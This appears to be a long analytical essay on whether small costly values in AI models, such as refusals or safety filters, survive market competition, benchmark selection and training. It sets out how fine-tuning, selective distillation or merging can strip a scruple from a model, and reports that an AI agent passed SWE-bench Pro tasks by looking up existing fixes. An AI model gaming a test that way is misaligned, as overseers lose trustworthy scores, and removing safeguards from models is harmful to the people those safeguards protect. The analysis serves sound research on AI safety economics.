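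AI developers have several ways to separate a costly trait from useful ones, as sexual recombination does in organisms. By fine-tuning a model on a modest number of examples, they can weaken a scruple and leave most of the model's skills in place. In distillation, they train a second model to imitate the first one's answers. If they use only answers to coding problems, the second model can learn to code without learning when to refuse, though it may pick up other habits that show in the answers. Model merging combines the weights of models that share a base model, so a skill one of them has learned can pass to another with different values. Separation is easiest in agent software, because the instructions, stored notes and tools are separate from the weights. An operator can install a better model and keep the old instructions, or delete a single line from them.

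If fine-tuners remove a scruple from some copies of the leading model, those copies compete with the rest, but the next big improvement may end that competition early. Suppose the scruple puts a copy at a 0.1% disadvantage each round, fine-tuners remove it from half of all copies at the start, and the next improvement comes 100 rounds later. By then, the copies without the scruple have 52.5% of the market. If the improvement arises in one copy at random and everyone switches to that copy's descendants, the scruple has a 52.5% chance of disappearing, compared with 50% if it caused no disadvantage.

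The result changes if engineers can add each improvement to both versions. No one then has to switch versions to get it, so market shares stay where they were and the competition continues. After 1,000 rounds and ten improvements, the lean version has 73% of the market, and after 5,000 rounds it has more than 99%. Hitchhiking protects a small cost only when improvements replace whole designs faster than they spread from one design to another.

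Improvements spread easily within one company, since a developer can retrain its own models however it likes, but they spread more slowly between companies. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast on the Epoch Capabilities Index in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. He suspects that both jumps came from large-scale training in reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. If he is right, a major improvement spread from one company to another in about a year, without Anthropic having to adopt OpenAI's values.

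Companies try to limit what competitors can learn from their models and research. Anthropic gave the evaluation organisation METR access to internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of what METR found informative in order to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI have also made distillation much harder for Chinese companies. These barriers keep a model's skills and values together, which makes it easier for values with small costs to hitchhike on large improvements in skill.

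### Overhead measured in days

When a whole industry is improving quickly, a useful way to judge a small overhead is to ask how long progress takes to make up for it. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, so that a year later a developer needs only a sixth of the computing power to get the same capability. If a value adds a fraction *h* to the computing power a model needs, and efficiency rises by a factor *G* a year, the equivalent delay is

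delay in years = ln(1 + *h*) / ln *G*

At a sixfold pace, an overhead of 1% equals 0.0056 years, or about two days.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Delay equal to a 1% overhead | Delay equal to a 10% overhead | Overhead equal to a six-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 days | 32 days | 13% |
| 6-fold | 2.0 days | 19 days | 23% |
| 20-fold | 1.2 days | 12 days | 41% |

The pace may now be faster than sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, which suggests that better methods account for much of their improvement. But neither source gives a new yearly factor. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring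 model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. The yearly factor can't be calculated from this record either, because it doesn't measure the effects of later reinforcement learning, where models learn much of their skill at science and programming.

Efficiency gains also differ between developers, so a single factor doesn't describe them all. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help large training runs much more than small ones. In his made-up example, the same technique raises efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in one that uses 100,000 times as much computing power. A developer that trains only small models would gain less than sixfold a year, so a 1%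 overhead would set it back by more than two days.

A two-day lag is also different from losing 1% every round. If the value only makes each model 1% more expensive to train, its developer stays two days behind a rival without the value, and the market share it loses depends on how many customers leave over a two-day difference. If the value slows research by 1%, the developer loses another 3.65 days every year and is more than five weeks behind after a decade. A rule about what a model may say to customers probably causes a fixed lag, while a rule that researchers must wait for approval before each experiment causes a growing one.

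### Anthropic's six-week delay

In one real case, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. In a passage StanislavKrym quotes, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If all progress at Anthropic had stopped for those six weeks, the loss would have been equivalent to a 23% overhead.

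But Anthropic delayed only one large training run and continued smaller-scale research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model puts the median delay to dangerous capabilities at only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. At a sixfold pace, that is an overhead of 1% to 1.5%. Researchers who keep working can start the January run with better methods than they had in November, and so recover much of the lost time. The commercial loss could still be larger than Lifland's figure, because customers may have to use the older model for six more weeks. It could also be close to nothing if, as one commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered, Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would spend the time on later stages of training anyway.

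A shorter delay can set a developer back more if it recurs. Anthropic also agreed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Those delays equal overheads of 7% and 15%. They arise because each new model would speed up all the other research, and the rule postpones its use every time.

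Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The company still had the largest share of business spending on models in 2026. We would expect this if the strength of its models outweighed the cost of those choices, but it is weak evidence, because some of the choices may have attracted staff or customers and so cost less than they seemed to.

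### When rivals improve equally fast

One objection to measuring overhead in days is that a rival may also be improving sixfold a year. The shared progress then cancels out, just as the common growth factor cancels out of the odds between an agent and its lean rival, and the 1% difference remains no matter how fast both improve.

The objection is correct for two competitors alike in everything else, but actual rivals reach the same improvements at different times. When efficiency improves sixfold a year, a lead of two months, well within Amodei's "few months", equals a 35% efficiency advantage. Suppose luck and talent typically move the gap between two developers by 60 days in either direction. A developer with a 1% overhead, which puts it about two days behind, is then ahead 48.7% of the time, compared with 50% without the overhead. With a 10% overhead, or 19 days, it is ahead 37% of the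 time. A hundred scruples at 1% each would put it about 200 days behind, and it would almost never lead.

How much the missing 1.3 percentage points matter depends on what happens to the loser. If the loser closes down or rebuilds its products on the winner's model, the winner's values spread even if they put the winner at a slight disadvantage. If the loser copies the winner's methods but keeps its own values, the two compete again with the same small difference, which adds up over enough rounds.

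Fast copying also limits how far ahead luck can put a developer. If developers matched each other's improvements so quickly that the gap between them typically varied by only two days, a developer with a two-day handicap would be ahead 16% of the time. A 1% overhead is therefore most dangerous in an industry where methods spread freely but values do not, for example where every developer publishes its training techniques but writes its own principles.

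## What tests, sales figures and training can register

A developer that is two days behind a rival may never learn that one of its values caused the delay. In some kinds of competition, the value is safer because its cost goes undetected. If a developer builds two versions of a model and keeps the better one, a cost can affect the choice only through what the developer measures. But if agents spend their earnings on copies of themselves, the cheaper agent leaves more copies even if no one compares the two. Similarly, if a firm reinvests its profits, a scruple that uses up 0.1% of its surplus slows its growth whether or not an accountant can find the loss.

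Much of the selection among today's AI models depends on an observer, such as a developer choosing between designs or a buyer choosing between products. For these choices, the smallest cost the observer can detect matters as much as the drift threshold.

### Costs that appear on a bill

Some costs are easy to see without testing whether a model has become worse at anything. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous material. Anthropic's researchers estimated how much the filters would add to the cost of running the model by sampling 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, counting the tokens each filter would read and write, and multiplying by the listed prices.

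The filters increased compute use by over 23%, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) treats as an obstacle to using them widely. Anthropic estimates that the next version adds about 1%. It uses a probe that reads the model's internal activations and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. On Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, such a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. The model itself needs roughly 54 billion, so the probe would add about seven parts in a million.

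A company that sees a cost on a bill can therefore reduce it deliberately, even if the cost is tiny and the company's benchmarks are noisy. It doesn't have to give up the value to do so. Anthropic, for example, kept the safeguard and cut its computing cost by more than 90%.

### What a benchmark can detect

A loss of performance is harder to detect. Suppose a developer tests whether a scruple lowers a model's benchmark score by running versions with and without it on separate random samples of *n* questions. If a model answers a share *p* of the questions correctly, the variance of a single answer's score is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.16 at 80% accuracy. The variance is 0.16/*n* for the average score and 0.32/*n* for the difference between two such averages. The square root of 0.32/*n* is the standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance.

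For a result to be significant at the 5% level, the measured gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2.80² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / gap²

Detecting a gap of one percentage point between two models at 80% accuracy takes about 25,000 questions per model. Detecting a gap of a tenth of a point takes about 2.5 million, because the number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

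A developer needs fewer questions if both versions answer the same ones. Some questions are hard for every model, and comparing answers question by question cancels out much of this shared difficulty. Miller (2024) recommended this method in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured its effect on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference was close to *p*(1 − *p*), half of what separate samples would give. At that variance, the developer needs 12,500 questions to detect a one-point gap and 1.25 million to detect a gap of a tenth of a point.

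| Questions per model | Smallest gap reliably detected, separate samples | Same questions for both |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.8 points | 11.2 points |
| 500 | 7.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 5.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 10,000 | 1.6 points | 1.1 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.16 points | 0.11 points |

Many benchmarks are at the top of this table. According to Wang, leading tests of AI agents often have fewer than 1,000 questions, and Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100.

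Asking each question many times also helps, because a language model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Wang used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, to compare two models trained from the same starting point. The noise from varying answers was about six times the noise from the choice of questions. With 36 answers to each question, the total noise fell to about a quarter of its level with one answer. If the same ratio held at 80% accuracy, about 680 questions would be enough to detect a one-point gap. The developer would still need about 24,000 answers from each model, so the method reduces the number of questions needed but not the computing time.

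Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands one passage may get several questions wrong. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, so the whole test is about as informative as 1,000 independent questions.

### Noise from the test itself

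Recent measurements suggest that real tests are noisier than many developers assume. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models and two sets of agent software. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Their standard deviation was over 1.5 points even at temperature zero, which is meant to make a model's answers as predictable as possible.

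At a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a developer would need about 35 runs of each version to detect a one-point gap, and about 3,500 runs to detect a tenth of a point. The result would hold only for those 500 tasks. That may be enough for a developer who wants a higher place on that leaderboard, but finding out whether the scruple makes the model worse at programming would require more tasks.

Graders, prompts and computers also introduce errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If more questions could average out the missing error, a developer would need about three to six times as many as the usual formula implies. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for two of its models because of problems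 with the test infrastructure. A model that solved 80% of the 477 would score between 76.3% and 80.9% on the full set, depending on how it did on the other 23.

Faults in the test environment can also exaggerate how much a value reduces a model's performance. Cursor, which makes AI coding software, examined how agents passed SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. In 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successes, the agent had looked up the existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor restricted internet access and hid the project's history, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. A model with the same skill that refused to look up answers could have scored about 14 points lower on the unrestricted test. A developer choosing models by that score would select against the refusal, even though it might not reduce performance in ordinary work.

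### Choosing the higher score anyway

An undetectable cost can still influence which version a developer keeps. Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model, one with a scruple and one without, on the same 1,000 questions and keeps whichever scores higher. If the scruple lowers the true score by a tenth of a point, the version without it wins about 53% of the time. If it lowers the score by one point, that version wins 79% of the time. Both gaps are well below the 3.5 points in the table.

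A more careful developer might replace the current version only when the alternative scores higher by a statistically significant margin. With a true gap of a tenth of a point, a lean challenger would replace the scrupulous version in about 3.0% of tests, and a scrupulous challenger would replace the lean one in about 2.1%. This stricter rule slows selection by making any change rare, but it still favors the lean version in the long run. If the developer repeated the test indefinitely with fresh questions, the lean version would be in use about 59% of the time, compared with 53% under the simpler rule.

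These figures assume that the two versions differ only in the scruple. In practice, a new release changes many things at once, and a two-point gain in coding would usually hide a loss of a tenth of a point.

### Sales figures and A/B tests

A company can also look for a cost in its sales figures. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) shows how difficult this is, using 25 experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms showed online advertisements to randomly chosen people. The campaigns cost $2.8 million in total, and most reached hundreds of thousands or millions of people.

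The effect of advertising on sales is hard to detect because most people buy nothing in a given week and a few spend a lot. For the typical retailer in the study, average sales over a two-week campaign were $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75. The campaign cost 14 cents per person. With a profit margin of 50%, it had to raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. An experiment with two million people, half of whom saw the advertisements, would usually detect that increase. An experiment with 200,000 people would miss it about three quarters of the time.

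Lewis and Rao's *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* covers 25 advertising experiments, only three of which could reliably distinguish a 50% return from no return. The median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger to distinguish a 10% return from none. In the published version (2015), the median confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide.

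Lewis and Rao infer that there is little "selective pressure" on how much firms advertise. For example, the online brokerages ETrade and TD Ameritrade had similar businesses and the same gross margin, but ETrade spent 12.6% of its revenue on advertising and TD Ameritrade about 1.8%. Either company could have had good reasons for its choice, and Lewis and Rao do not regard the comparison as conclusive. But if competition can allow a difference of almost eleven percentage points of revenue to persist, it may also allow a scruple that costs 1% of revenue to persist.

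However, wasteful advertising can hurt a firm even when its managers can't measure the effect well enough to cut it. If ETrade's extra advertising achieved nothing, it still left the company with less money to invest. A 1% difference in growth between two firms would take thousands of years to distinguish from their usual volatility, but it would reduce the wasteful firm's expected share from the first year.

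In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some customers one version of a product and the rest another. The size of the effect the company can detect depends mainly on what it measures. When the standard deviation of sales is ten times the mean, as it was for these retailers, detecting a 1% fall in sales takes about 16 million customers in each group, and detecting a 0.1% fall takes 1.6 billion. If an AI company instead measures whether subscribers renew, and 90% do so each month, detecting a 1% relative fall, to 89.1%, takes only about 17,000 subscribers per group. Detecting a 0.1% fall takes 1.7 million. A company with 400 million subscribers could in principle detect a fall of 0.01%.

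Data on customers' earlier behaviour can make the test more precise. Lewis and Rao cite a study in which such data removed half of the variation, which is as good as doubling the number of customers. Running the test for longer may not help, because each extra week adds noise as well as information. If the effect in the next week is less than half of the average effect so far, including that week makes the result less certain. Companies therefore have a statistical reason to keep tests short. A two-week test of a model that declines to flatter its users could register the disappointed users who leave at once, but not the trust that others develop over a year.

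Buyers and outside analysts usually can't randomise. In Lewis and Rao's example, an advertiser targets people who are 10% more likely than others to buy its product. Simply comparing people who saw the advertisement with people who did not would show a difference 600 times larger than the effect the advertisement needs to pay for itself. Comparing the customers of a scrupulous AI company with those of a less scrupulous one would have the same problem, since the two groups probably differed before they chose.

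### How training acts on differences no one tests

Training can act on a cost that nobody is looking for. After each batch of examples, the optimiser, the program that adjusts a model's weights, calculates which small change to every weight would have reduced the error, or loss, and makes that change. It does this without building two complete models and comparing them. Over many batches, small changes in a consistent direction add up, while random ones mostly cancel out.

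The arithmetic for training resembles that for two firms with different growth rates. If each training example pulls on a model weight with average strength *g* and noise σ, the accumulated pull exceeds two standard deviations of the accumulated noise after about (2σ/*g*)² independent examples. In a training run on ten trillion independent tokens, the weakest pull that could pass this threshold would be about 1.6 million times smaller than the noise in one token. Real tokens are far from independent, because tokens in the same document have a lot in common. If only one in a thousand counts as independent, the weakest detectable pull is about 32 times stronger.

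The optimiser also gradually loses the effect of old examples. Developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. If ηλ is one in 100,000 and each step averages a million independent tokens, a weight mainly reflects the last 100,000 or so steps. The weakest pull that stands out from the noise is then about 220,000 times smaller than the noise in one token, however long training continues.

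Training can still register far smaller effects than a benchmark can, mainly because it uses far more data. Suppose a model is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each task it completes successfully. If a scruple lowers its success rate from 80% to 79.9%, the difference exceeds two standard deviations after about 1.3 million attempts with the scruple and as many without it. A benchmark would need about as much evidence, but the developer generates these attempts for training anyway. The optimiser can also use them to adjust thousands of other habits at the same time, and no one has to suspect beforehand that the scruple lowers the success rate.

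The optimiser can only respond to a cost that affects the loss or the reward. If a refusal lowers the success rate on training tasks, training will weaken the refusal unless the developer also rewards it. If the refusal's only cost is that it drives away customers after release, it has no effect on the weights until someone turns the customers' behaviour into training data.

### Circuits that perform equally well at different costs

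Weight decay is a test case for cost pressure because it penalises large weights even when they don't harm performance. A neural network can contain several circuits, or internal mechanisms, that give the same answers. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses this to account for *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns a rule that works on new ones.

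In one study, a neural network's main task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. One circuit in the network memorises the answers and another calculates them. Both answer every training question correctly, so training accuracy cannot distinguish them. With enough training examples, the calculating circuit can give equally confident answers with smaller weights. The network learns this circuit more slowly, but weight decay, which penalises large weights, then favours it, and the optimiser strengthens it while weakening the memorising circuit.

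Varma and colleagues predicted that the advantage would shift to memorising when there were few examples, because memorising a short list takes only small weights. They trained networks on all the sums until they had learned the rule, then continued training on a small part of the data. Below a critical amount of data, the networks went back to memorising and failed on nearly all new sums. The strength of weight decay did not change that amount. It should affect how quickly one circuit replaces the other, but not which one needs smaller weights.

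Near the critical amount, the two circuits cost about the same, and neither reliably eliminated the other. In at least 6 of 200 runs, the network ended up with a mixture that got only some new sums right. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of passes through the data before learning the rule completely. In a simplified mathematical model, Varma and colleagues also found that the best combination can keep the costlier circuit at reduced strength even when the difference in cost is clear. In a contest between an agent and its lean rival, by contrast, a constant cost drives the agent's odds towards zero.

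Later work estimates how long replacement takes. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive a delay proportional to

ln(squared size of memorising weights / squared size of calculating weights) / ηλ

In the experiments, the ratio in the logarithm was between 7.5 and 28.5. Ignoring constant factors, with a learning rate of 0.001 the formula gives roughly 2,000 to 3,400 steps for a weight decay of 1, and 200,000 to 340,000 for a weight decay of 0.01. By this formula, a network trained for 50,000 steps would switch circuits with a weight decay of 1 but not with 0.01.

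Such a result may mean only that training ended too soon, even if it looks like a threshold below which the pressure has no effect. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026), a further study by the same group, held the overall size of the weights fixed throughout training. The networks still learned the rule, but the wait grew exponentially with the size of the weights, roughly doubling for each 10% increase, so a developer who stopped early would have concluded that large weights prevented learning.

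Gradient noise disturbs the weights at random with each batch, so weight decay can't shrink them all the way to zero, however long training runs. The delay-law paper puts the minimum for their squared size at ησ²/λ, where σ is now the noise in a batch. Weakening the decay a hundredfold raises this minimum a hundredfold and slows the approach to it. Weight decay can remove little from a circuit whose weights are already close to the noise level.

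Researchers disagree about how far weight decay explains grokking. Grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) attributes it to the size of updates relative to the weights, not the size of the weights alone. Raising the learning rate could trigger it at chosen points in training. Layer normalisation, a common component of language models that rescales signals inside the network, also altered the delay in Truong, Doan and colleagues' experiments. A language model also needs thousands of circuits for different purposes, whereas the network trained on the addition task had two that did the same job. So the experiments show that training can replace a mechanism just because it is inefficient, but we can't infer from them how fast this would happen to honesty in a large model.

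### The measured costs of safety

Researchers call the performance a model loses through safety training the *safety tax*. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce it in reasoning models, defines it as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if there is no drop. If measured carelessly, a drop due to chance would count as a tax under this definition. Even if safety training had no effect, comparing the models before and after it on the same 500 questions at 80% accuracy would show a drop about half the time, averaging 1.4 percentage points in those cases.

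The safety tax also depends on the method. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work that balanced safety and reasoning better by training on shorter chains of reasoning, and other work that froze the weights most important for reasoning before safety training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that a loss is unavoidable. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers added synthetic examples to a model's early training data and found only a marginal effect on general abilities. They expect developers to adopt safety methods more readily if the methods are simple to add and reduce capability only slightly.

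A separate filter can also make a model less useful by blocking harmless requests. The first Constitutional Classifiers increased refusals on ordinary Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic described as not statistically significant. If a model normally refuses 2% of requests, detecting an increase of that size takes about 23,000 conversations with the filters and 23,000 without. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for the newer system. Detecting an increase that small by comparing overall refusal rates would take about 1.2 million conversations in each group, though a company can also count the requests its filter blocks and check a sample for mistakes.

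| Cost | What a developer needs to register it |
|---|---|
| 23% more compute, or 1% | A sample of exchanges and a price list |
| 0.38 points more refusals, from a base of 2% | 23,000 conversations per group |
| 1% fewer renewals, from a base of 90% | 17,000 subscribers per group |
| 1 point lower on a benchmark, from 80% | 12,500 questions, the same for both models |
| 0.1 points lower on a benchmark, from 80% | 1.25 million questions, the same for both models |
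| 1% lower sales, when purchases are as uneven as in Lewis and Rao's data | 16 million customers per group |

A small disadvantage is therefore easier to find and remove deliberately when it comes from a separate filter than when it comes from a model's weights. An engineer can see on the bill that a filter uses 0.1% of a company's computing power and switch it off. Few benchmarks could detect a 0.1-point drop in the success rate caused by a trained scruple, and an engineer who did find it would have to retrain the model to remove it. But the next round of reinforcement learning might weaken the scruple without anyone intending it, while the filter would stay the same until someone decided to change it.

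## Whether market theory predicts that costly firms die out

A value can put a firm at a disadvantage even if none of its managers knows what it costs. Since the 1950s, economists have used this idea to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit against the objection that managers lack the information and tools to calculate how. They argue that competition removes the firms that fall short, so the survivors behave as if they had maximised profit, whatever their managers intended. Taken literally, this *market selection hypothesis* means that no firm can keep a costly value for long.

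### The original argument

The economist Armen Alchian gave a cautious version of this prediction in 1950. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, stress that he required a surviving firm only to make positive profits and do better than its actual competitors. In a race, Alchian wrote, "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". By this standard, a firm that gives up 1% of its profit for a principle is safe if every rival wastes 2% on something else.

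Milton Friedman's 1953 version is better known and stricter. He argued that businesses that act like profit maximisers will prosper and gain resources to expand. Other businesses will tend to lose resources and can survive only with outside money.

Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson later modelled firms that grow by reinvesting their earnings. They assumed fixed prices and gave every firm the same technology, so one way of running a firm was always the most profitable, and the firms that used it came to dominate. Under these assumptions, a costly value would not last in the long run, because a firm that held it would fall behind at the same rate every year.

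But growing firms change the prices of what they buy and sell, which can change which firm is the most profitable. In Blume and Easley's 2002 model, which includes this effect, only profit maximisers remained in any steady state. But the economy did not have to reach a steady state, and inefficient firms could drive out efficient ones. Maximising profit does not ensure survival in Schaffer's model either, but there the reason is market power, which lets firms gain by harming their rivals.

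### Spending on values as consumption

The clearest result in favour of the hypothesis concerns investors. *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) studies complete markets, in which people can insure against or bet on every possible event. An investor's survival in these markets depends only on the accuracy of their beliefs and on their discount factor, the weight they give to next year's consumption relative to this year's.

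Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, work through a simple case. Each year one of several events occurs. A trader with discount factor β consumes a fraction 1 − β of their wealth and invests the rest in securities that each pay out after one event, dividing the money according to how likely they think each event is. If *p* is the true probability of an event and *q* is the trader's estimate, then

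survival index = ln β − Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

The sum covers all events and is zero when the estimates are correct. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning their consumption falls towards zero.

In this model, it doesn't matter what the consumption buys, so a firm that spends part of its surplus on its values and invests the rest is in the same position as a slightly impatient trader. If it invests 0.1% less each year than an otherwise identical rival, its wealth relative to the rival's shrinks by 0.1% a year. That ratio approaches zero, but it takes 693 years to halve.

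The comparison also depends on what the rival does with the money it saves. A lean rival by definition invests it, but an actual competitor may spend it on a yacht, which slows growth as much as donating the same amount. In this model, an owner who each year spends 1% of her wealth on herself and 3% on her principles will outgrow a selfish owner who spends 5% on himself.

Accuracy can also make up for the cost of holding a value. Suppose an event has a 50% chance each year and the lean rival puts it at 53%. The mistake costs the rival about 0.18% a year, which is more than the other firm's 0.1% overhead, so the firm with the overhead survives and its rival vanishes.

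When both investors have the same beliefs, they buy the same securities in the same proportions and have the same luck, so the effect of the overhead is visible immediately. Two real firms have different luck, which can outweigh a 1% cost for thousands of years.

The proof assumes that total output stays within fixed limits, and Blume and Easley warn that the result may fail if the economy grows too quickly. Kwon and Larsen (2025), in *Long-run survival in limited stock market participation models with power utilities*, note that a trader's share of consumption can fall to zero even if the amount they consume does not. In a growing economy, a costly firm can likewise lose share while it grows. If a rival without the cost grows by 2% a year, a firm with a 0.1% cost will have grown more than 400,000-fold by the time its wealth relative to the rival's has halved.

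### How fast mistaken investors lose their wealth

Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studied a growing economy in which some investors are wrong about the average growth rate. An investor's survival index then also depends on risk aversion, and only the investor with the lowest index survives. With output growing at an average logarithmic rate *g*, the index is

survival index = ρ + γ*g* + *e*²/2

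where ρ is the investor's yearly discount rate, γ is relative risk aversion, and *e* is the error in the expected growth rate divided by the yearly volatility of output. Risk aversion matters because, in this kind of model, people who dislike risk also dislike postponing consumption, so they spend more now if they expect to be richer later.

An overhead equivalent to 0.1 percentage points of extra impatience raises the index by 0.001. If the economy grows by 2% a year, having a risk aversion of 2.95 instead of 3 cancels that increase. Yan similarly found that slight differences in preferences could let an investor with persistently wrong beliefs dominate the market.

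When investors have identical preferences, the mistaken ones do die out, but Yan's calibrations showed the process to be "excessively slow". The squared term helps explain this. Suppose output has a volatility of 3% a year and an investor overestimates its growth by a quarter of a percentage point. With a risk aversion of 1, the investor's relative wealth shrinks by about 0.35% a year and typically takes 200 years to halve. Because the mistaken investor holds different assets from the others, luck also affects their relative wealth. By the rule for two firms, the loss takes about 2,300 years to exceed two standard deviations of luck.

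Selection is much faster when an investor makes many mistakes simultaneously. Fedyk and Walden (2007), in *High-Speed Natural Selection in Financial Markets with Large State Spaces*, found that the time needed to eliminate irrational investors is often inversely proportional to the number of stocks. If they last 500 years in a market with one stock, they last about one year in a market with 500. In the model calibrated to American stocks, they last about fifty years. Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013), in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, calculated that an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20% loses almost 95% of their wealth in about 25 years, or roughly 11% a year.

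These fast results apply to values that distort many decisions. A firm whose convictions make it misjudge demand for each of 500 products could lose far more than it would from any one of those mistakes, whereas a firm that gives 0.1% of its wealth to charity loses 0.1% however many products it sells.

### Incomplete markets and other preferences

If people can't insure against or bet on every event, investors with correct beliefs may lose their wealth to investors with wrong ones. In one of Blume and Easley's cases, overoptimistic investors push up the price of an asset. Investors with correct beliefs see that it is a poor buy and sensibly consume more of their wealth instead, so the optimists, who save more, end up with all the wealth. A value that makes its holder save for the distant future could succeed in the same way, even if it also leads to some poor investments.

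Kwon and Larsen model a restriction that more closely resembles a scruple. One trader can hold both stocks and safe loans, while the other can't hold stocks, much as a firm's principles might rule out a profitable line of business. If the two are equally patient, the restricted trader's share falls to zero. If the restricted trader is more patient, both can survive. For example, when dividends have a volatility of 20% a year and both traders have a risk aversion of 0.5, the proof shows that both survive if the restricted trader's discount rate is between 0.5 and 1 percentage point lower than the other's, provided the model's other conditions hold.

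Stockholders and traders who don't hold stocks can coexist because the reward for holding stocks depends on how much of the economy each group owns. When stockholders own little, they must still bear all the risk of the stock market, so the reward for bearing it is high. As their share grows, the reward falls, and at some point the other traders save enough to make up for the stock returns they miss.

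Borovička (2011), in *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences*, changed investors' preferences instead of the market. In Yan's model, a single parameter sets both investors' dislike of risk and their reluctance to postpone consumption. Borovička separated the two and found that investors with more and less accurate beliefs can both survive forever, at settings that economists consider plausible. High risk aversion raises the reward for holding risky assets, which helps optimists because they hold more of them. But mistaken beliefs help investors survive because they may lead them to save more or take better-paid risks, and a value that only adds to spending has no such effect.

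### A simulated market that stays out of equilibrium

Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, treated investment strategies as competing species. In their simulation, value investors buy a stock when it looks cheap, trend followers buy when its price has been rising, and noise traders buy and sell largely at random. Each group reinvests what it earns. From most starting points, the market moves, on average over many runs, towards a mix in which all three groups earn about 2.05% a year and noise traders hold about 43% of the wealth.

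Individual runs rarely follow this path. After 200 simulated years, the groups' shares often differed from the equilibrium by more than 20%, and some large shifts took over a century. The amount of noise had a large effect on the pace, but changing how strongly wealth responded to profits, from a tenth of the normal rate to three times it, made little difference.

Scholl and colleagues explain the slowness with a formula like the one for two firms. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return divided by the volatility of its returns. Confirming a difference of *D* between two yearly Sharpe ratios at two standard deviations takes about (2/*D*)² years. The S&P index of American shares has a ratio of about 0.5, so confirming that a strategy's ratio is 20% higher takes about 400 years. A cost of 0.1% a year lowers the ratio of a fund with 20% volatility by only 0.005, which would take about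 160,000 years to confirm.

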